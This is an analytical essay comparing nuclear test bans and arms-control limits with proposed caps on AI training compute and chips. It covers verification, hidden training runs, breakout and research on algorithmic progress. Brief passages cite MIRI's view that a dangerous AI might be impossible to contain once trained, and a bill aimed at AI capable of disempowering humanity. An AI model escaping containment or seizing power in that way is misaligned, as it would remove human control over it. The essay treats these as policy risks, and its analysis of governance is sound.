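India's experience in 1998 fits this assessment. Its government announced that it had successfully tested a two-stage device that May, with a yield of about 45 kilotons. Foreign seismologists estimated a lower yield, and in 2009 K. Santhanam, who had helped to run the tests, said that the device had fallen well short. If one explosion left this much doubt, simulation alone would presumably have left more. North Korea needed six explosions to go from a first test of less than a kiloton in 2006 to one of well over 100 kilotons in 2017.

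### Who was right about the ban?

India refused to sign the test ban in 1996. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, argued that the treaty banned explosions but let the nuclear powers keep refining their weapons with other techniques, and that a real ban would have stopped those too. India also wanted to keep the option to test, and it carried out tests two years later, but its argument deserves an answer whatever its motives.

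American opponents of the laboratories made a similar case from the opposite political direction. In *End Run*, a 1997 study of stockpile stewardship for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, Christopher Paine and McKinzie argued that the programme's new machines would let designers carry on developing weapons. Paine had earlier worked with von Hippel on the one-kiloton limit. The Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico watchdog organisation, states on its resource page *Nuclear Weapons* that the laboratories "never stopped designing new weapons", and gives the B61-11 as an example.

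Garwin agreed that the treaty permitted such work, but thought the ban would still be effective because military commanders want reliable weapons. He argued that a laboratory could design and even build a new warhead within its range of experience, but no one could be fully confident in it without testing. Governments with reliable weapons would have no good reason to replace them with doubtful ones. Kimball (2025), in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, makes the same general claim, that the taboo on testing impedes more advanced designs.

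The critics were right that the ban would not freeze the arsenals. The W76-1's fuze made the submarine force much better at destroying missile silos, a serious military change, without violating the ban. The critics were also right that designers would keep their skills. Garwin acknowledged that a large part of stewardship existed to preserve the ability to design and test new weapons if the treaty collapsed.

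But the B61-11 is weak evidence that the laboratories were designing new warheads, since its nuclear parts came from an old one. The Study Group also expected a later earth penetrator to be a new design, but the version the laboratories studied would have put an existing B61 or B83 into a stronger case. The critics have several good examples if "new weapon" means new military capability, but no American weapon in service if it means a new nuclear design.

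Garwin's prediction holds up well for radical designs such as the X-ray laser, which has not come back. But he was too confident in expecting nuclear powers to limit themselves to maintaining existing types, because France replaced proven warheads with models it had never exploded. Those models don't refute the claim that large departures are impractical, since they stayed close to a tested concept.

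The ban also blocked some safety improvements. The academies described proposals to keep a warhead's plutonium apart from its explosive until someone armed it, so that an accident would be less likely to scatter plutonium. This would have required a new primary, which would have needed testing. However, the academies doubted that the proposals were worth the cost and the risk to reliability, even if testing had been legal.

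### Physics, or policy and money?

The lack of new American designs might have had little to do with the ban. According to the academies, warhead technology had plateaued in the 1970s and early 1980s, as the designs that interested the armed forces approached physical limits. The laboratories had also explored weapons that produced extra neutrons or less fallout, but none had won lasting military support. By the time testing ended, the armed forces were not asking for any new design that would need to be tested.

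Congress and successive presidents then restricted the work directly. A 1993 law, in force for ten years, barred research that could lead to a new warhead below five kilotons. Congress stopped funding the later earth penetrator in 2005, and then the Reliable Replacement Warhead. In 2010 the Obama administration promised not to develop new warheads and to use only tested designs when extending the life of old ones.

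The United States also had almost no capacity to make pits after Rocky Flats closed. The academies concluded in 2002 that this would limit production of additional warheads of tested designs more than the lack of testing would. They also thought that the lack of new weapons to develop hurt the laboratories' ability to recruit and keep staff more than the lack of tests did.

These constraints explain much of the record up to about 2018, but less of it afterwards. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review asked for new capabilities, Obama's restriction no longer applied, and spending rose sharply. Yet the W87-1 and W93 both rely on tested designs, and the W76-2 is an old warhead with its yield reduced. If policy and budgets had been the only obstacles, we would expect the laboratories to have proposed something quite different from their old warheads.

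The lack of testing therefore seems to hold designers back when a government wants new weapons. It is hard to say by how much, because the armed forces might have chosen familiar designs anyway. For most of the period since 1992, however, they did not ask for anything the ban would have stopped.

### Accusations and threats, 2025–26

By early December 2026, no country had openly resumed explosive nuclear testing, but the moratorium was under more pressure than at any time since the 1990s.

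President Trump's October 2025 order to begin testing nuclear weapons was confusing because it was directed to the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon), while the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear explosions. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that Russia had just tested a cruise missile and a torpedo, both nuclear-powered. Lewis first guessed that Trump meant delivery systems, which the United States already tests regularly. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the planned work "system tests" without nuclear explosions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025).

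The administration gave a more worrying explanation in February 2026, when DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Trump had been referring to nuclear tests by Russia and China (DiNanno, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said the United States would return to testing on an equal basis. According to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026), Yeaw ruled out huge atmospheric explosions and gave no date.

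DiNanno also accused China of a specific test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. The alleged method of concealment was decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. The best result on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. In hard rock like that at China's Lop Nur site, the academies expected a factor of 20 to 40. For a 300-ton explosion, that gives an apparent yield of:

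300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 tons, up to 300 ÷ 20 = 15 tons

The international monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. It sometimes detects much smaller events, and on the day in question it recorded two, 12 seconds apart. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, said these data alone could not establish the cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could have come from an explosion, but added that an earthquake could look similar, especially in data from a single station. Yeaw thought it very unlikely that the cause was anything other than an explosion.

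China called the accusation completely groundless and a pretext for American testing. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that the accusation fitted earlier speculation by non-governmental experts. The charge may be true even though nobody has confirmed it, since the network would struggle to identify a muffled test of this size.

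If China did conduct a test of a few hundred tons, it could have learned something useful about compact weapons and primaries. An experiment just above the threshold of a chain reaction would have told it much less. The United States conducted more than 40 such experiments during the 1958–61 testing halt, by Garwin's count, mainly to make sure that an accident would not set off a warhead. They would violate today's zero-yield standard.

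On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. NNSA (2026) described the experiment as non-nuclear. Scientists released chemical and radioactive tracers, recorded the explosion with seismometers and other sensors, and will use the data to check their detection models.

Three weeks earlier, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association had said that the administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test that year but was probably still exploring how to conduct one.

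Inspections could settle some of these accusations, but the treaty's inspection system cannot operate until the treaty enters into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American warhead agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. In October 2026 *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for mutual visits to nuclear sites. Three days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said such reports did not match the facts, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026).

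## Which AI limits resemble a test threshold, and which a stockpile limit?

Several AI proposals would cap the compute used in a single training run, much as the 150-kiloton limit caps the yield of a single nuclear test. No such cap is in force anywhere. Laws that mention FLOP mostly use it to decide which developers have to file reports. The hardware proposals resemble SALT and START less closely, because most of them would make countries declare their AI chips without limiting how many they own.

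### Bans on single training runs

Article IV of the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The 1974 treaty had no such middle band. The band starts at one per cent of the level at which the ban begins, so a nuclear equivalent would have required American designers to get Soviet approval for any test above 1.5 kilotons. Approved training runs could also use only techniques on an official list, whereas weapons designers could try whatever they liked below 150 kilotons. Article IV is therefore much stricter than the treaty, and the amount of work that continued under the test threshold is a poor guide to how much would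 continue in the middle band.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, the further training that adapts an existing model, and is aimed at models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so no government could recall them. People could keep using them but not retrain them heavily. The test threshold similarly left the large bombs of the 1960s in service.

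A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. That is very little for a leading AI company. MIRI set the limit below the size of runs developers had already completed, partly because it expects better methods to make a 10²⁴ FLOP run more capable by the time any agreement takes effect.

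An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap has the same ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and regulates AI systems from 10²¹. The two texts count differently, though. The draft treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, and it doesn't explain how to count a run that uses the simpler 8-bit operations now common in training. Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Suppose that a developer performs 4×10²⁴ operations in 8-bit format:

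actual operations: 4×10²⁴

16-bit equivalent: 4×10²⁴ × (8 ÷ 16) = 2×10²⁴

32-bit equivalent: 4×10²⁴ × (8 ÷ 32) = 10²⁴

Under Scher and colleagues' rule, this run is four times the limit. If the draft treaty's parties converted every operation to its 32-bit equivalent, the same run would be barely legal. START's negotiators had to settle a similar question when they decided how many warheads to attribute to each missile.

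Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. The appendixes to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* also define training computation more broadly, to include fine-tuning and data preparation. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. A developer therefore could not split one huge project into several runs and declare each one legal. American negotiators had a similar worry in 1974, when they rejected a quota on tests because a country could set off several devices at once.

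### Numbers that only trigger duties

The best-known FLOP numbers in law trigger duties for developers but do not cap training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, who must report critical safety incidents and, if they are large companies, publish a safety framework.

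American federal policy has used 10²⁶ in the same way. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report runs above that size. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, uses the same number to define the "advanced" systems it would cover, according to the legislative summary site Congress Docket.

| Text | Training computation | What happens above that number |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
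| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Earlier draft treaty | 10²¹ FLOP | Regulation |
| Earlier draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁵ FLOP | Registration |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, testing and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports; safety frameworks from large developers |

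A trigger can still help a government prepare for a cap, because it gives the government practice in counting FLOP and a list of who is training what. But a trigger has no counterpart among the nuclear limits. The 1974 treaty would have been a trigger if it had allowed tests of any size and only required each side to report the large ones.

### Limits on hardware

Article V of Scher and colleagues' agreement covers clusters of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Governments would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities. They would then update a register of the chips every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving any, and keep counting broken ones until inspectors had certified their destruction.

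Article V looks a lot like START's system of declarations and inspections, without START's ceiling. It does not limit aggregate compute, so a country could lawfully own ten million H100s as long as it declared them and let inspectors monitor their use.

Article VI comes closer. It would let the agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The purpose is to prevent breakout, since a country with a large reserve of chips could leave the agreement and build a dangerous system before others reacted. New START capped empty launchers for much the same reason. A production limit would eventually limit the total as well, because chips wear out or become obsolete:

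total chips ≈ chips made per year × years each chip stays in use

If factories made one million chips a year and each chip lasted four years, the number in use would level off at about four million. Article VI gives no figure and doesn't specify whether to count chips or computing capacity. Counting chips would repeat the weakness of SALT I's launcher limits, unless the agreement's separate restrictions on chip design stopped chips from becoming more powerful.

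The American government came close to enforcing country ceilings in 2025. A rule that the Biden administration issued that January would have allowed most countries to import roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, with no such ceiling for close allies. The Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). The United States would have limited its customers' imports without limiting its own holdings. The rule was therefore closer to nuclear export controls than to START, in which each side accepted the same ceiling.

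The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, is more like the SALT I freeze on new land-based launchers. It would halt construction of new U.S. data centres until Congress passed laws against AI's dangers, without reducing the capacity companies already have. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, the halt would cover sites above 20 megawatts that also have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Twenty megawatts would power roughly 14,000 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of servers and cooling.

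The closest match to START is an idea that some AI researchers have discussed informally, in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached an agreed level of capability. An inspector can confirm that a chip is in pieces much more easily than check what a working chip is computing. The difficulty is knowing how many the other side started with. Suppose that a country has 100 chips, hides five, and agrees to keep only ten:

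declared chips kept + hidden chips = 10 + 5 = 15

A side that keeps its full allowance and hides five more chips exceeds a limit of 10 by 50 per cent, but a limit of 50 by only 10 per cent. Deep cuts therefore need a much more accurate initial count than shallow ones. Supporters of the idea think intelligence agencies could get within about 5 per cent of the true number, but two published estimates of the Chinese company Huawei's chip production in 2025 differ by 50 per cent.

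### How long a forbidden run takes

Article V's limit of 16 H100s makes most sense as a way of enforcing the ban in Article IV. In Scher and colleagues' example, a cluster that small needs two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who wanted to break the ban faster would need a larger cluster, which Article V would require them to declare.

With chips at half their peak 8-bit speed, as in that example, larger clusters take much less time:

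| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

Aguirre can start checking hardware at a much larger cluster size because the ban starts at a much higher level of compute. Under that plan, chips in a fast-linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s at their 16-bit rating, would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep working. A cluster just below this size would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

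The table also shows that a per-run cap does little to restrict total computation. The owner of 100,000 H100s could lawfully complete a run of nearly 10²⁴ FLOP every three hours, or about 3,000 runs a year. Only an aggregate compute limit would reduce that number.

### A limit on running one system

Aguirre's other ban, on running any AI system at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, fits neither category. It applies to finished models in use, not to training. A country could also run any number of separate systems, as long as each stayed below the limit. One system at the limit would need about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rating.

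The nuclear counterpart, if there is one, is the SALT II rule that no new land-based missile could carry more than ten warheads, which limited how powerful each deployed unit could be. AI systems are harder to tell apart than missiles, though, because a thousand models could work together on one task. Aguirre deals with this by counting all the computation that contributed to an output, including the work of other models. This makes the limit harder to evade, but an inspector would have to trace which systems had supplied work to which others.

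### A test leaves data, a training run leaves a model

A training run combines two of the four steps of a weapons programme, testing and production, because it produces a model that the developer can copy and start using the same day. A nuclear test destroys the device and leaves measurements, so a country still has to build and deploy warheads to gain a weapon from it.

A per-run compute cap is harder to work around than the test threshold was. The American W88 warhead entered service with a yield three times the limit because its designers could manage without a full-yield test. AI developers can use small runs to predict how a large model would perform, but they can't release the large model without carrying out the large run. Under a cap, they would have to reach the same capability some other way.

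It also makes a single violation far more valuable. The American proposal to tolerate slight, unintended breaches of the test threshold was reasonable, because a 160-kiloton test gave the Soviet Union very little more than a 150-kiloton one. But a country that secretly completed one very large training run would have the AI that the cap was meant to prevent. MIRI argues that a dangerous AI might be impossible to contain once it existed, so inspectors would need to stop the run before it finished.

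A large training run can take weeks or months, which leaves time to intervene, unlike a nuclear explosion. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine the partly trained model and order a pause if its capabilities looked worrying.

### Capping an input

Yield measures a weapon's output, while FLOP measure an input to training. A better-designed 150-kiloton warhead may be smaller and lighter, but its explosion is no larger, whereas two training runs of the same size can produce models of very different ability. The nuclear equivalent of a FLOP cap would be a limit on the plutonium in each test device, and designers would have responded by getting more yield from each gram. AI developers already get more capability from each FLOP by improving their algorithms, so any fixed cap limits capability less over time.

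MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. A developer can calculate a training run's FLOP before starting, and inspectors can check the figure against the chips and the time used. In this respect, a FLOP cap is easier to obey than the 1974 threshold, which weapons designers could exceed by accident.

But negotiators would have to set the limit without knowing what it would prevent. Developers use scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors on unfamiliar text will fall as they scale up training. Those errors are only loosely related to what the model can do in the world, and the predictions hold only if methods and data stay the same. MIRI calls its own 10²⁴ limit a gamble that this much computation is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. American officials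 in 1974 knew roughly which warheads a given threshold would affect.

Both draft treaties therefore provide for changing the threshold. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the head of its technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The earlier draft treaty provides for an annual review. The United States and the Soviet Union never lowered the 1974 threshold, but a FLOP cap that stayed fixed for as long would become much less effective.

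The main American bill against superintelligence instead bans systems based on their capabilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines the banned systems in two ways. One is an AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is an AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither the summary nor Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives a compute figure.

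The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had said that existing models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories have today.

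Unlike any FLOP limit, a ban of this kind restricts the thing its sponsors fear. However, a developer could break the law without knowing it until training was over, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Because the bill covers possession, funding and use as well as development, the nuclear agreement it most resembles is the 2017 prohibition treaty, which every nuclear-armed state boycotted. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

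### Chips are also laboratory equipment

A warhead in a silo doesn't help anyone design the next one, so START could halve the number of deployed warheads without taking equipment away from the laboratories. AI developers use the same kinds of chip to try out ideas, train models and run the finished product for customers, so a cap on chips would also limit the equipment available for research.

An aggregate compute limit would therefore restrict research in a way that START never did. A better comparison would be a ceiling on the supercomputers at Los Alamos and Livermore, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union accepted one. SALT and START only slightly affected warhead research, but that is no reason to expect a ceiling on chips to affect AI research as little.

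Such a limit would also sacrifice more economic value. A surplus warhead has almost no civilian value apart from its nuclear material, while even an old AI chip can do useful work. This is why Scher and colleagues chose to let countries keep their chips under supervision. They acknowledge that this shortens the breakout time. A country that expelled the inspectors could immediately use its existing chips for a forbidden run. If the world had dismantled its chips and factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

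### Finding a hidden training run

An underground explosion sends a signal through the earth that other countries can record without permission. The long dispute over Soviet tests was about their size, not whether they had happened. A training run sends no such signal, so other countries have to find the chips and then establish what they are doing.

Only the largest data centres are easy to find. Scher and colleagues think that those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably locate those with around 10,000. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

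These estimates are more worrying given how little time a forbidden training run could take. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies might or might not find, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and a cluster of 100 could do it in four months. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to find such clusters. A cap at 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to police, since even 1,000 chips would need 32 years to reach it, but it would also allow far more powerful models.

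Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have several ways to check their use:

- Operators declare what they are computing, and inspectors repeat some of the work to see whether the results match.
- Sensors measure electricity, heat and network traffic.
- Engineers connect the chips with slow cables, which are adequate for running a model but too slow for training a large one across many chips.

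All of this requires access to the site, so it is more like START inspections or the cable measurements of 1988 than monitoring by distant seismometers. Better security features inside the chips might eventually allow remote checks. Scher and colleagues estimate that these features would take two to five years to develop, and propose that, until then, owners switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify.

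Verification could also fail as models improve. Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't helping with forbidden research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were too weak for this to matter much. AI now does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so confirming that a data centre was only running finished models would rule out less forbidden research than Scher and colleagues assumed.

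### Can anyone count and cap AI?

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject the whole comparison in an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They call it a category error to apply arms control's counting and capping to AI, which is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapon. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes the category-error argument, using ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

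Their example is a good objection to limits on how people use AI. It is weaker against a per-run cap, because inspectors can measure how much computation went into training a model without knowing whether it will write briefs or phishing emails. Scher and colleagues also point out that the supply of advanced chips is unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies a machine that the most advanced factories need.

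Dodge and Hochberg rely on this concentration themselves. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing, including chips already abroad. That policy would require governments to know where the chips are, just as a treaty would. Both approaches also face the problem of smuggling, which Dodge and Hochberg describe with examples such as a Singapore case over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

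Export controls have a clear advantage over a treaty because they don't need Chinese consent. A treaty would require American inspectors inside Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. Scher and colleagues propose terms that don't depend on trust, since each side could use its own intelligence agencies and block any run large enough to need approval. But they accept that in 2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to such terms.

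Dodge and Hochberg go further and put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". The nuclear record doesn't support that much confidence. The Soviet Union accepted ceilings on its missiles and eventually allowed foreign inspectors at its test site. But it had refused on-site measurement of its tests for years, and both sides already had enough weapons to deter an attack when they agreed to stop adding launchers. A government that believed it was behind in AI, and that the leader would gain a decisive advantage, would have much less reason to accept a cap just because it trusted the inspections.

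## How much AI research fits beneath a per-run cap?

Even if every country obeyed a per-run cap, researchers could use smaller training runs to look for better methods, and past experience suggests they would find many. It is less clear how much those methods would achieve without large runs, or how soon they would let developers reach a forbidden capability without exceeding the cap.

### What past discoveries needed

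Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements that developers used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pretraining, the large first run that produces a model. For each improvement, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, went back to the paper that introduced it and added up the FLOP of every model trained for that paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. Five examples show the range:

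| Improvement | Purpose | FLOP for all experiments | Hardware, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into pieces for the model to read | 9×10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of nearly all current language models | 4×10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4×10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's training over the memory of many chips | Negligible | 50 |
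| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation in Transformers | 6.2×10²⁰ | 2.5 |

Scher and colleagues would ban any single run that reaches 10²⁴ FLOP. The experiments behind the Transformer used one 25,000th of that. The researchers trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100 chip.

Nine of the 36 improvements needed negligible FLOP. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers can check that the answers match without training a whole model. Developing them may still take many chips for a short time, as ZeRO did. A per-run cap would affect this work about as little as a nuclear test ban affects work on a warhead's fuze.

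Barnett then asked how many of the 36 improvements researchers could have developed under various limits. They could have developed about half with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that used on the order of 10²¹ FLOP. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A per-run cap would exclude even fewer improvements, because Barnett added together all the experiments in each paper. Suppose a team trains 30 models with 10²⁰ FLOP each. The total of 3×10²¹ FLOP exceeds GPT-2's training compute, but each run uses only about a tenth as much as GPT-2 did. The team would break a limit on total FLOP set at GPT-2's level but easily comply with a per-run cap at that level.

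The experiments have been getting larger. Among the improvements that needed more than negligible computation, the FLOP used grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). The computing speed that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If FLOP and hardware capacity kept growing at these rates, the median improvement in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

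A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would not necessarily block half of all new methods in 2028, because the trend's 10²⁴ FLOP is again a total for all of a paper's experiments. If a typical team divided that total equally among ten runs, the individual runs would take another two and a half years to reach the cap. Researchers also tend to use the chips they have, and would presumably be more careful if they had fewer, so the compute measured by the trend may be well above what they needed.

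Barnett's method also leaves out a lot of computation. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and later teams often have to confirm new methods at a larger scale. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish most of their methods, and the catalogue excludes post-training.

Of these omissions, failed experiments matter less for a per-run cap, because a laboratory could lawfully carry out a thousand of them if each was small enough. Confirming a method at full scale is a bigger problem, because it can require a single run above the cap. Weapons designers had a similar difficulty with their largest warheads under the 150-kiloton limit.

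Barnett also counts every improvement equally, whether it saved 5 per cent of the computation or 95 per cent. If the few most valuable methods depended on large runs, a cap could allow most discoveries and still prevent much of the progress.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the most valuable methods depend on large runs. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, then tried to identify which methods were responsible.

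Their measure was the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain result and a new one needs 20, the gain is 5. They trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same result. Most changes produced a gain of less than 2. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, produced a gain of 7.9. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for data and for methods they had not tested, the total stayed below 100.

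To explain the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared them by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer. To reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. The advantage of the Transformer grew as the models improved, so Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

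352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The published total is a factor of 3,360 before rounding. The first two changes become more valuable with scale and account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have been worth only a factor of 20.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restrictions on computation, including legal ones, might slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers would no longer gain efficiency simply by training larger models with known methods. They might also miss new methods that look mediocre in small runs and become valuable only in large ones.

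But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 77 times larger than the 2023 runs in their calculation. Researchers who obeyed it could still get the full advantage that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the Transformer. They would lose only the extra advantage from runs above the cap. A new method that was useful only above 10²⁴ FLOP would not help a developer who obeyed the cap, but it could greatly help a government planning a breakout.

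The 3,360-fold figure is also uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from the research group Epoch AI, points out that the LSTM experiments in an earlier version of the study used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The estimate for 2023 therefore extrapolates across about five powers of ten in compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. They also ran no experiments on training data.

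Another group divided methods in much the same way. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguished compute-dependent advances, which help mainly in large runs, from compute-independent ones, which help at any size. From published results they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, which they classed as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods they examined had gains below 2. They then tested several methods on two small models, one with about 50 million parameters and one with about 110 million:

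| Method | Class | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

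A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. The two compute-dependent methods reduced efficiency in the smaller model but came close to a gain of 1 in the larger one. A researcher limited to the smaller model would probably have abandoned both.

The compute-independent methods helped at both sizes, but their combined gain fell by almost half in the larger model, which counts against the claim that they work equally well at any scale. The experiment tested only two sizes, about a factor of two apart, so it can't show whether the decline would continue. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions could slow progress without stopping it. That seems right, but their evidence gives little indication of how much slower progress would be.

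Better data may matter more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. Together, they improved it about 1.57-fold a year.

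A cap a hundred thousand times lower than 10²⁷ FLOP would still allow all of those runs and most work on selecting and cleaning text. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection helps small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think the main benefit of newer designs was to make very large runs possible by preventing them from breaking down. A per-run cap would make that kind of progress much less useful.

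### Predicting a run that nobody may carry out

AI developers use scaling laws much as weapons laboratories use simulation. The most common form predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). E is a floor, the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. Researchers train many small models and choose E, A, B, a and b to fit the results. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so if they divide the computation well between model size and data, they can write the law in terms of computation alone:

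loss = E + K ÷ Cᶜ

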